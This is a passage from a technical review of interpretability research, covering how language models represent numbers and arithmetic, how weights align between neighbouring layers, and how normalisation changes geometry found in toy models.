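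The substantive question is how regular the collection is. An algorithm should treat all numbers alike, whereas rules of thumb can have gaps. Some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found don't respond to every problem that matches their rule. But Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of regular waves, and these approximations gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. A mostly regular system with many local exceptions would be consistent with both findings.

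### Which shape fits best?

The researchers who found circles, helices and digit codes each had a particular shape in mind. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six shapes and a baseline on the same activations. They read the activations at the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications, at five layers in each of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. Their list of 108 quantities includes the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer.

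For each quantity, they first found a subspace in which the average activation changes with its value. They then calculated each shape's "evidence", the probability it gives to the observed activations, averaged over all the ways of placing the shape in that subspace. Extra flexibility lowers the evidence unless it improves the fit enough. The winner in most comparisons was a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. If $s$ is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ribbon uses the functions

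$$s, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi v}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}, \quad s\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T}, \quad s\sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}.$$

| Shape | Description | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | Helix whose radius changes with the value | 1,208 |
| Torus | Two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Baseline | Smooth cubic curve without a period | 13 |
| Circle | One period | 4 |
| Open helix | Circle that advances along a line | 2 |

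A ribbon or a torus was the best shape in all 338 comparisons where the lead was clear enough to identify one exact shape. Ribbons were mostly best for quantities that span the two-digit range, such as the numbers being added and their sum. The torus was best in many cases for last digits, which start over at 0 after 9.

Kumar and colleagues present the result as a refinement of the helix, which seems right. The ribbon becomes an ordinary helix when the weights of its last two functions are zero, so with hundreds or thousands of problems per comparison, even a small but regular deviation from the helix can make the ribbon fit better. They also tested only a helix with a single period, so the results don't show that the ribbon fits better than the four-period helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. The comparison does show that a single plain circle, the shape in the simplest account of modular addition,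 almost never fits best.

A shape found for one quantity may also come from a related one. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the product of the last digits, $3 \times 7 = 21$, fixes the final 1 of the answer, so a shape found for that final digit may come from the 21. To test this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and fitted each shape again. They call a shape "owned" if its lead over the baseline grew, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned and 1,077 were inherited. The rule is strict, since a shape counts as inherited even if it still beats the baseline by a wide margin after the removal. Still, none of the shapes for carries or answer digits were owned, which is a good reason not to assume that a neat curve for the carry is the model's own code for it.

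### How much of the causal effect does the shape keep?

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations inside a subspace with its average and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell. They did this for the full subspace (typically nine dimensions) in which they had found the quantity, and for the part of it (at most five dimensions) that the winning shape occupies.

| Model and task | Full subspace | Shape's subspace | Share kept |
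|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | 21.5 | 15.0 | 70% |
| GPT-J, multiplication | 11.2 | 7.6 | 68% |
| Llama, addition | 6.3 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Llama, multiplication | 4.0 | 2.2 | 55% |
| Pythia, addition | 15.5 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Pythia, multiplication | 20.0 | 13.8 | 69% |
| All | 12.6 | 7.7 | 61% |

Patching gave nearly the same overall share. In this test, the researchers replaced the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another problem. They then measured how much the score of the other problem's answer rose, minus the average effect of random subspaces of equal size. For 12 core quantities, such as the operands and the units carry, the score rose by 1.70 with the full subspace and by 1.02 with the shape's subspace, or 60% as much.

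These effects are concentrated in the middle layers of the network. In GPT-J addition, removing the shape's subspace for the core quantities lowered performance by 39.0 points at layer 14 but only 1.2 at layer 4. If the shapes served only to output the answer, we would expect the largest effect in the deepest layer tested.

The 61% doesn't measure how much of the calculation uses ribbons and tori. Both interventions act on the directions that a shape occupies and don't move activations along the curve, so a different curve through the same five dimensions would give the same number. Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare the shape's subspace with other five-dimensional parts of the full subspace, which might keep a similar share. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test is more specific to the shape, because they inserted the values that the helix predicted.

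Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four of the study's criteria: the quantity is readable, its shape has strong support, the shape is owned, and removing it clearly affects the answer's score. One of the 46 is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J addition, where removing the ribbon's subspace at layer 20 lowered the score by 35.5 points. Ownership did not predict causal effect: removal had a clear effect for 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones.

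### A circle that the addition does not use

Language models represent the months as a circle with a period of twelve, but at least one model does not use the toy networks' method to add months. A model using that method would answer "six months after August" by turning halfway round the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, computes $6 + 8 = 14$ with the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 into February.

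They showed this by moving activations between prompts. At layer 18, they identified the small subspace that carries the result and copied its contents from "six months after August" into ordinary addition problems. The model then tended to answer 14. Copying from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different answers, although both sums mean March. Copying from $6 + 8$ into a question about months made the model answer February. When the model got a month question wrong, copying its result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the error came from converting the number back to a month.

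A circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22–25, after the model has computed the sum. The causal experiments of Engels and colleagues remain valid because the model does represent the month in the question as a point on a circle, but it uses a different representation to do the addition.

That code is also periodic, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same six angles. This probably explains why the transplants also raised the score of 114 and sometimes made it the model's answer.

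Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. On calendar questions, about 17 of them receive one number through the gate and the other through the second factor of the SwiGLU activation. These neurons multiply their two inputs directly, as the trigonometric identities require. ReLU networks have to approximate that multiplication. In ordinary addition, though, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both factors, so they don't simply carry out the identities one product at a time.

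The circular representation has therefore transferred to Llama better than the algorithm has. Small networks and Llama both represent numbers as angles at several frequencies and combine them into angles for the sum. But a network trained on addition modulo 12 works in that modulus throughout, whereas Llama works in base 10 and applies the modulus afterwards. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama is poor at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24.

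Yudin (2026) reaches a similar view in an informal personal research note, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, which compares Llama-3.1-8B with a two-block toy transformer that had learned division modulo 97 using twelve circles. Llama did not have those circles and got only 3% of such problems right, but Yudin reproduced its base-10 periods.

### What decimal notation, tokens and text change

The periods depend on how numbers appear in the training data. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the embeddings had no consistent periods, and the result varied with the random starting point and the training method. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared every time.

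The reason is that splitting numbers into tokens makes the addition modular. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the model must output a final token of 300, because $700 + 600 = 1{,}300$ and the 1 carries over. Every output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps round, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL developed no periodic features when they trained it from scratch on single-token addition.

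Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. Models that learned addition in base 15 represented remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, whose only prime factor is 2, the periods were arbitrary. Changing the base therefore changed the geometry, at least in models trained only on arithmetic.

Models trained on ordinary text can also get the same periods from how often different numbers occur in that text. Counting each number from 0 to 999 in the training text gives peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so a peak in a model's embeddings may reflect only these counts. For this reason, Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

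| Training text or network | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10? | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | Yes | 85.4 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | Yes | 28.8 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random with the same overall frequencies | Yes | About 0 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), ordinary text | Yes | About 0 |

Whether a number's remainder can be read from a language model depends on which words and other numbers appear near that number, and on the model's architecture. The peaks alone are weak evidence that a language model represents numbers the way a toy model does.

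Some language models write long numbers one digit at a time from left to right, so they have to estimate each carry before they have written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In the final layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each possible output digit, and each cluster splits into groups for carries of 0, 1 and 2. The ten clusters are unsurprising in a layer that is about to output a digit, but the split by carry is more informative because it separates, for example, a 3 that includes a carry from one that doesn't.

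Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, the estimate is $1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$, so the carry is 1. Noise is most likely to change the carry when the true value is close to a whole number, such as 0.99 or 1.01, and they report that errors follow this pattern. The wrong digit is usually off by one. Networks trained on single-token modular addition don't make this kind of error because they never have to carry.

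## Does the alignment of weights between layers carry over from MLPs to transformers?

Researchers can measure geometric continuity, the alignment of weights between neighbouring layers, without first finding features. Jeong and colleagues measured it in a toy MLP, a small transformer that they could retrain, and released language models, so their study is a useful example of a complete transfer test.

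The toy model, a 16-layer MLP trained on MNIST, isn't fully synthetic, since its inputs are real images whose features nobody has listed.

### Singular vectors and the continuity measure

One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

Each part takes the amount of the input that lies along $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. The parts are ordered from largest $\sigma_k$ to smallest, so $v_1$ and $u_1$ are the leading input and output directions introduced earlier. The $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_k$.

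For a network with $L$ layers, the continuity on the input side is

$$C_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \big|\,v_1^{(l)} \cdot v_1^{(l+1)}\big|,$$

and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the same average for $u_1$. The formula uses absolute values because reversing both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves the matrix unchanged. A score of 1 means that every layer responds most strongly to the same input direction, while random directions in the toy's 256 dimensions would score about 0.05. The comparison makes sense because the toy has a residual stream, $h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{ReLU}(W_l h_l)$, so every layer reads from and writes to the same space.

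Neighbouring matrices can get a high score by sharing one strong direction, even if they are much less similar in their other directions. In the toy network with ReLU, the leading input directions scored 0.96, but the second-strongest ones scored only 0.20, and the average over all directions, weighted by $\sigma_k^2$, was 0.25.

The shared direction also need not be a feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) adds an attention head to a version of the 2022 toy model and proves conditions under which singular vectors match features. Predictions based on this match held in the toy model, GPT-2 and Pythia. But singular vectors are always perpendicular, so several features can match the singular vectors of one matrix only if the features are nearly perpendicular too, which the five directions of a pentagon are not.

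### Earlier findings on aligned layers

The best-known theoretical result concerns a different alignment. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied networks without activation functions on two classes that a linear boundary can separate. They proved that each weight matrix approaches a rank-one matrix, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T}$, and that the $u_1$ of one layer lines up with the $v_1$ of the next. This alignment is between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction, whereas continuity compares input directions with each other. They saw a weaker form of the effect in AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, but there they measured how far one singular value dominates each matrix, which doesn't show that the directions of different layers agree.

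Alignment between successive matrices is weak in larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, slight alignment appeared among the leading directions soon after training began and then became more diffuse. In the transformer, the alignment was visible between the query and key matrices, where a theory of linear networks is most likely to apply because no nonlinearity separates them.

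In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) computed the Jacobian of each block in image classifiers with residual connections. This matrix describes how a block's output changes when its input changes slightly. After training, the leading singular vectors of these Jacobians matched across depth, even in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. They did not match before training or in trained networks without residual connections.

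Li and Papyan left transformers as an open question. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, then found matching Jacobians in more than 30 trained language models but not in untrained ones. But in most of the language models, the length of an input's activation vector grows exponentially with depth, whereas in the image classifiers the activations move in equal steps along a line from layer to layer.

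A Jacobian depends on the input and combines everything in a block, so it cannot show which weight matrix is responsible for the alignment. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, compared the weights directly. For every neuron in one layer, they found the neuron in another layer with the most similar weights, then summarised these best matches in a single score. Adjacent layers of open language models were more alike than distant ones, and layers 7–12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct formed a cluster. Min and Wang explain that similar activations would have been weak evidence of similar weights, because the residual connection copies each layer's input forward and so keeps activations similar even when the weights are unrelated.

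These studies established that neighbouring layers of language models are related. Jeong and colleagues add experiments on why training produces this relation.

### The ablations in the toy MLP

They trained versions of the toy model with one part changed at a time. The table gives averages over three runs. "Accumulated gradients" are the gradients summed over training, and they are scored the same way as the weights.

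| Toy network | Continuity of accumulated gradients | Continuity of weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections and ReLU | 0.961 | 0.959 | 97.6% |
| Activation function removed | 0.851 | 0.257 | 90.9% |
| Residual connections removed | 0.106 | 0.360 | 72.7% |
| ReLU replaced by a rotation-equivariant function | 0.480 | 0.435 | 95.7% |

The function in the last row rescales the vector $W_l h_l$ to length 1. It is nonlinear, but rotating a vector before rescaling it gives the same result as rotating it afterward, so the function doesn't single out the neuron axes as ReLU does.

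Across six image datasets, the network with residual connections and ReLU always scored above 0.92, and the one without an activation function always scored below 0.27. The gap remained at depths from 4 to 32 layers. The absolute values are less reliable than the differences between conditions, because the score without an activation function ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 with other widths and training schedules.

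The most accurate network in the table is also the most continuous, but continuity isn't simply a sign of successful training. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in continuity. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the toy network was 97.0% accurate and had a continuity score of 0.846. With a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.7 instead of zero, it was 96.5% accurate and scored 0.194.

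### Why neighbouring layers receive similar gradients

Jeong and colleagues propose two causes. One is that residual connections make the gradients of neighbouring layers agree. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_l$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\, h_l^{T},$$

where $h_l$ is the layer's input and $\delta_l$ describes how the loss depends on the result of $W_l h_l$. Each layer only adds to the stream, so $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$ are similar, and training pushes both layers to respond to similar input directions.

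The timing supports this explanation. In one run, the gradients' continuity was already about 0.95 before the first update, when the weights were still random and scored 0.04. The weights' continuity then rose to 0.96 during training. Without residual connections, the first gradients scored only 0.36 to 0.37. The explanation can't be complete, though, because the weights of the network without residual connections ended up more continuous than its accumulated gradients (0.360 against 0.106).

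A trained matrix is the sum of its random starting values and all its updates, so the gradients' direction is visible in the weights only if the updates are larger than the starting values. Jeong and colleagues tested this by setting the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, to make small updates. The weights' continuity was then only 0.047, the level expected by chance. With the same small updates but much smaller starting weights, it rose to 0.958.

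Accuracy moved in the opposite direction, falling from 96.8% to 88.5%, so the toy model can classify digits well without continuity. Aubry and colleagues found that language models whose Jacobians match more closely do better on benchmarks, but the toy result is a reason not to assume that the alignment itself improves performance.

### Why the layers need a shared coordinate frame

The other proposed cause explains the network without an activation function, whose accumulated gradients scored 0.851 and whose weights scored only 0.257. Each layer of that network multiplies the stream by $I + W_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. As in the earlier example with two weight matrices, one can insert a rotation $R$ between two layers and undo it in the next step:

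$$(I + W_2)(I + W_1) = \big[(I + W_2)R^{T}\big]\big[R(I + W_1)\big].$$

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and both layers respond only to the first coordinate:

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their leading input directions are identical, so the continuity is 1. If $R$ is a quarter turn, the new weights are

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

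The network's output is unchanged for every input, but the cosine between the leading input directions has fallen to 0.55. The aligned version has the same loss as this one, so the layers' coordinate frames can slowly rotate relative to one another, which Jeong and colleagues call rotation drift.

The researchers observed the effect of drift in a linear network with very small starting weights. Continuity rose to 0.96, then collapsed to 0.16 by the 14th pass through the training data. In another run, they removed from every update the part that only rotates the layers' frames, and continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period of the earlier collapse. Removing 70% of that part delayed the collapse until the 26th pass. Each result comes from a single run. Even with the full correction, continuity later declined to 0.53 for reasons the researchers did not identify. Still, this is strong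 evidence that drift causes the collapse in this toy linear network.

The loss doesn't change along these rotations, so the gradient has no component in their direction and cannot directly cause the drift. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, rescales the update of every weight separately, which can turn the update away from the gradient. At the peak, the rotating part made up 86% of the update's length. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives quantities that stay constant in residual networks and transformers when training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Adam doesn't train this way, so the amount of drift may depend on the optimiser as well as the architecture. Jeong and colleagues also trained the linear network with a simpler optimiser, and its weights again scored low (0.075). However, the updates in those runs never outweighed the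 starting weights in the leading direction, so the runs don't show whether the frames drifted.

With ReLU, layers can no longer rotate freely. Rotating one layer's frame changes the output, and training then corrects the change. When Jeong and colleagues rotated the layers of a trained ReLU network by moderate random amounts, continuity fell from 0.958 to 0.776 and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 50.2%. In the linear network, they could make similar rotations without changing the output.

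Leaky ReLUs show how strong the activation function has to be. The smaller the factor by which the function multiplies negative numbers, the further it is from linear:

| Factor for negative numbers | Continuity of weights |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.257 |
| 0.9 | 0.265 |
| 0.7 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.532 |
| 0.3 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 |
| 0 (ReLU) | 0.959 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that ReLU matters because it breaks the rotational symmetry, not because it is nonlinear. Their main evidence is the low score of the rotation-equivariant function, 0.435. But that network's accumulated gradients scored 0.480, almost as low as its weights, so most of the loss of continuity happens before drift between the layers' frames could contribute. The frames also shouldn't be able to drift independently in this network. Rotating them all together leaves continuity unchanged. Rotating each layer differently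 would also require a rotation on the residual connection, which the weights cannot produce when the block contains a nonlinear function.

The reverse test used functions that single out the neuron axes but are linear. Shuffling the coordinates gave a score of 0.138, and scaling each coordinate by its own fixed factor gave 0.163. This makes sense because the network is still a chain of matrices, so neighbouring layers can absorb a rotation as before. Singling out the axes and being nonlinear therefore both seem to matter. A shared frame explains the linear networks well, but not why ReLU keeps the gradients so much more coherent than the equivariant function does.

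### Retraining a small transformer

The intermediate model is a Llama-style transformer with 34 million parameters, eight layers and a stream of 256 dimensions, trained for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia text. In the toy model, one matrix per layer both reads from the stream and writes to it, whereas each layer of this transformer has seven matrices that either read or write, but not both. In the MLP block, the matrices Gate, Up and Down contain the vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ of the SwiGLU neurons described earlier.

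The table gives each matrix's continuity on the side connected to the residual stream, which is the input side for matrices that read from the stream and the output side for matrices that write to it. The two middle columns compare the small transformer with and without the MLP's activation function.

| Matrix | Small transformer | Activation removed | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (reads) | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.82 |
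| Key (reads) | 0.627 | 0.668 | 0.77 |
| Value (reads) | 0.209 | 0.237 | 0.13 |
| Gate (reads) | 0.662 | 0.366 | 0.80 |
| Up (reads) | 0.225 | 0.359 | 0.61 |
| Attention output (writes) | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.89 |
| Down (writes) | 0.554 | 0.517 | 0.70 |

The activation function acts only on the output of Gate, and Gate is the matrix whose continuity fell substantially without it. The continuity of the query and key matrices did not fall. We would expect this from the toy result if an activation function stabilises the matrix whose output it acts on. Gate's continuity was even higher with ReLU (0.820) and GELU (0.804) than with SiLU.

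Up rose instead, from 0.225 to 0.359. Without the activation function, the block multiplies the outputs of Gate and Up, so the two matrices have interchangeable roles and end up with almost the same continuity. The activation function therefore seems to shift alignment from Up to Gate as well as increase it. The comparison with the toy model isn't exact, because multiplying the two outputs is itself nonlinear and the normalisation remained in place. This remaining nonlinearity may be why Gate stayed well above chance.

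Jeong and colleagues attribute the continuity of the query and key matrices to the softmax that converts their matches into attention weights. They could not test this, because removing the softmax would change the attention mechanism. The value matrix has no nonlinearity applied to its output, and its continuity was low in every version of the transformer. When the researchers applied SiLU to the values, continuity increased. They ran this experiment three times, so the result is better supported than the Gate result.

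The low score for values in Llama does not seem to be an artefact of measuring that matrix alone. The value and output matrices act one after the other with no activation function between them, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other, and only their product affects the model. That product was also far less continuous on the input side than on the output side, where it scored 0.80. Llama's layers thus write their attention results in similar directions but read from more varied ones.

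The other proposed cause, residual connections, remains untested in transformers. Without them, the small transformer had a perplexity of 1,700, compared with 42 for the normal version, and every matrix had a continuity score below 0.07. A model that has learned almost nothing would have low continuity whatever the cause, so this result provides little evidence about the role of residual connections. Two versions without normalisation diverged during training. Li and Papyan could not train 16-block image classifiers without residual connections, so they used 8 blocks. A shallower transformer might allow the same test.

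Each version in the table's two middle columns is also a single run. The drop in Gate is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is unknown how much the other scores would vary between runs, so the small increases for the query and key matrices may be noise.

### Llama and other released models

Llama-3.1-8B has a much clearer pattern than the small transformer. Every matrix except the value matrix scores at least 0.61 on the side connected to the residual stream, which is the input side for matrices that read from the stream and the output side for those that write to it. Most score close to chance on the other side, though the gate matrix is a partial exception, with 0.57 on its output side. The single pattern in the toy network has therefore become two in Llama, one for matrices that read and one for matrices that write.

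The small transformer shows only part of this division. Its attention output matrix scores lower than its value matrix, the opposite of what the account predicts. The evidence for the cause therefore comes from a model that shows the pattern incompletely, and nobody has retrained the model that shows it in full. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the pattern becomes clearer with size and longer training. The toy model gives a reason to expect this, because the updates have to outgrow the starting weights.

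They looked for the same pattern in five more language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. For each type of matrix, they measured how much of the variation among the layers' leading directions fits into three dimensions. A high share means the direction changes gradually with depth. The input-side pattern held in all five models. On the output side, the two writing matrices had shares of 31–81% in four models, but only 13% and 19% in Gemma-3-12B.

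The researchers also tested each attention head separately in 12 models. Heads have no fixed order, so they matched each head with the most similar one in the next layer and compared the result with the best match among random vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query heads scored 0.37, ten times chance but much less than the 0.82 for the whole matrix. The value heads were the least continuous of the three reading types in all 12 models.

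OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B were exceptions here. In OLMo-2, which normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, the output heads were only 1.5 times as continuous as expected by chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B had unusually low scores for its whole query and key matrices, 0.20 and 0.14, and Jeong and colleagues have not found out why. Its softmax acts on queries and keys as in the other models, so a nearby nonlinearity evidently does not guarantee high continuity.

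Researchers could test the timing on the Pythia models without training new ones, because the developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Aubry and colleagues have already used these checkpoints to show that the Jacobians of Pythia's blocks become more alike during training. If the toy model's explanation is correct, the gradients of neighbouring layers should align before the weights do, and each matrix should become continuous only once its updates outweigh its initial values.

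## How do normalisation and attention change a geometry found without them?

Most of the toy models so far have neither normalisation nor attention. Normalisation can change a geometry because it scales each vector by an amount that depends on every feature in it. The 2021 framework paper set this variable scaling aside.

### What normalisation does to a toy code

For a vector $x$ with $m$ entries, the two common versions are

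$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i^2}} \odot \gamma.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Apart from the learned scale, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{m}$.

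Suppose a toy code has a single active feature with strength $a$ and unit direction $w$, so $h = aw$. RMSNorm returns $\sqrt{m}\,w$ for every positive $a$, where $m$ is the dimension of $h$. The next block's input therefore identifies the active feature but not its strength.

Normalisation preserves some information about a feature's strength $a$ if every vector also contains a constant component of size 1 at right angles to $w$. The normalised vector, which has length 1, then has coordinate $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$ along $w$. For strengths of 1, 2 and 4, this coordinate is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97, so it rises with strength but levels off towards 1.

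With several features, the reading of feature $i$ becomes

$$\frac{f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)}{\|h\|}.$$

The numerator is the toy model's reading, but the denominator depends on everything else in the vector, so even perpendicular features affect each other. In the example with $a = 1$, adding another perpendicular feature of strength 2 lowers the first reading from 0.71 to $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$.

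Much of the toy geometry survives this division. All readings shrink by the same factor, so their signs and ratios don't change, and a ReLU still removes negative interference. Normalisation also makes pentagons easier to read in one respect. Without normalisation, a feature of strength $a$ causes false readings of $0.309a$ on its two neighbours, so no fixed offset works for every strength. If that feature is alone in the vector, normalisation makes the false readings 0.309, so an offset of −0.31 removes them whatever the feature's strength.

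Normalisation distorts a shape if its points are at different distances from the origin. It only rescales a circle of months or digits centred on the origin, because the points are all equally far from it. A belief triangle centred on the origin would collapse into a ring, because uncertain beliefs differ from certain ones only in their distance from the centre. The triangle would survive if all its points had the same component perpendicular to its plane, three times as long as the distance from the centre to a corner. Its corners would then be pulled in by only about 5%.

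Normalisation can also make a feature's reading rise and then fall as a steering vector gets longer, which may partly explain Hewitt's finding that the same vector steers differently at different lengths.

Very small toy models exaggerate the effect of LayerNorm. In two dimensions, subtracting the mean leaves only the difference between the two entries, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of that difference, so a pentagon would become two points. In 4,096 dimensions, subtracting the mean removes only one of them.

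The learned scale can change the angles between directions. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but after scaling by $\gamma = (2, 1)$ their cosine is 0.6. A reported angle is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers say whether they measured it before or after scaling. Architectures also differ in where they normalise. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each block's output as well as its input.

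### A shared length couples independent features

The length varies much less in a vector with many active features. If 100 nearly perpendicular features are active at strength 1, the length is about 10, and it changes by only about 5% with 90 or 110 active features. If one of the 100 features increases in strength from 1 to 2 and then to 4, its strength divided by the vector's length rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and then to 0.37, which is almost proportional. Saturation is mainly a problem for features that dominate the vector, as they do in a toy model with one or two active features.

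Attention may be more sensitive. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) consider a head that should use only one kind of information, such as a token's position. They prove that when normalisation comes before the head, other information can affect the head's scores unless each kind lies on its own sphere and the spheres are perpendicular. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 10 and 9.5. If an unrelated feature lengthens the first token's vector by 10%, normalisation reduces that token's score to about 9.1, and the second token now has the higher score. A change in the length of the current token's vector would scale both scores equally, so their order would not change.

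Menary and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a small transformer trained on addition. In that model, 90% of the vectors its heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, so the trained model had approximately the spherical structure. When they added 11% random noise to the lengths of queries and keys, 1% of sharply focused heads switched to a different token.

The researchers also trained a version that normalises the queries, keys and values instead of the block's input, which removes the need for perpendicular spheres. It was about as accurate as the original on familiar problems (91.0% against 91.4%) but much less accurate on more complex ones (46.8% against 66.7%). The noise was artificial, and the researchers did not directly observe unrelated features interfering in this way, so we don't know how much the possible problem described by the theorem matters in language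 models.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Training a transformer without normalisation is difficult, as Jeong and colleagues' two failed runs illustrate. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) instead removed it from the smallest GPT-2 model after training. The method replaces each token's standard deviation with a fixed average. LayerNorm then becomes linear, so researchers can fold it into the neighbouring weights.

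Replacing all of LayerNorm's standard deviations at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim replaced them one layer at a time, with some training after each step. The first token and end-of-text tokens had separate averages until late in the process. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. The final loss on OpenWebText, the training collection, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. On the Pile, a broader collection, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

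In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty on differences in standard deviation between vectors at different positions.

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText loss with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
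| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Further training didn't close the gap. On the Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 but a median of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. A very small number of sequences raised the average, apparently because the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong predictions. Averages on familiar text can therefore miss rare failures.

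These results are good evidence that GPT-2 can work with almost the same scaling for every token, and therefore that a toy model without normalisation isn't missing something essential to language modelling. They are weaker evidence about the original GPT-2, which stopped working when its scaling became fixed. The extra training that restored the loss may also have changed the geometry. Baroni and colleagues released their models, so researchers could check this by comparing the angles between token vectors before and after removing normalisation.

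Removing LayerNorm helped one common interpretability method but not another. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component directly changes the output scores by treating the final normalisation as a fixed scaling. For attention heads in the original small model, its average error was 49% of the average true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the scaling really is fixed, so the error was zero. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, didn't improve, so its errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

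Some parts of GPT-2 do rely on the vector's variable length. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP block have large output weights but change all the output scores about equally, which by itself would not affect the probabilities. They can still lower the model's confidence by lengthening the vector, because the final LayerNorm then shrinks the differences between scores. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss of the original model but not of the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. A feature that works only through the vector's length has no counterpart in the 2022 toy model.

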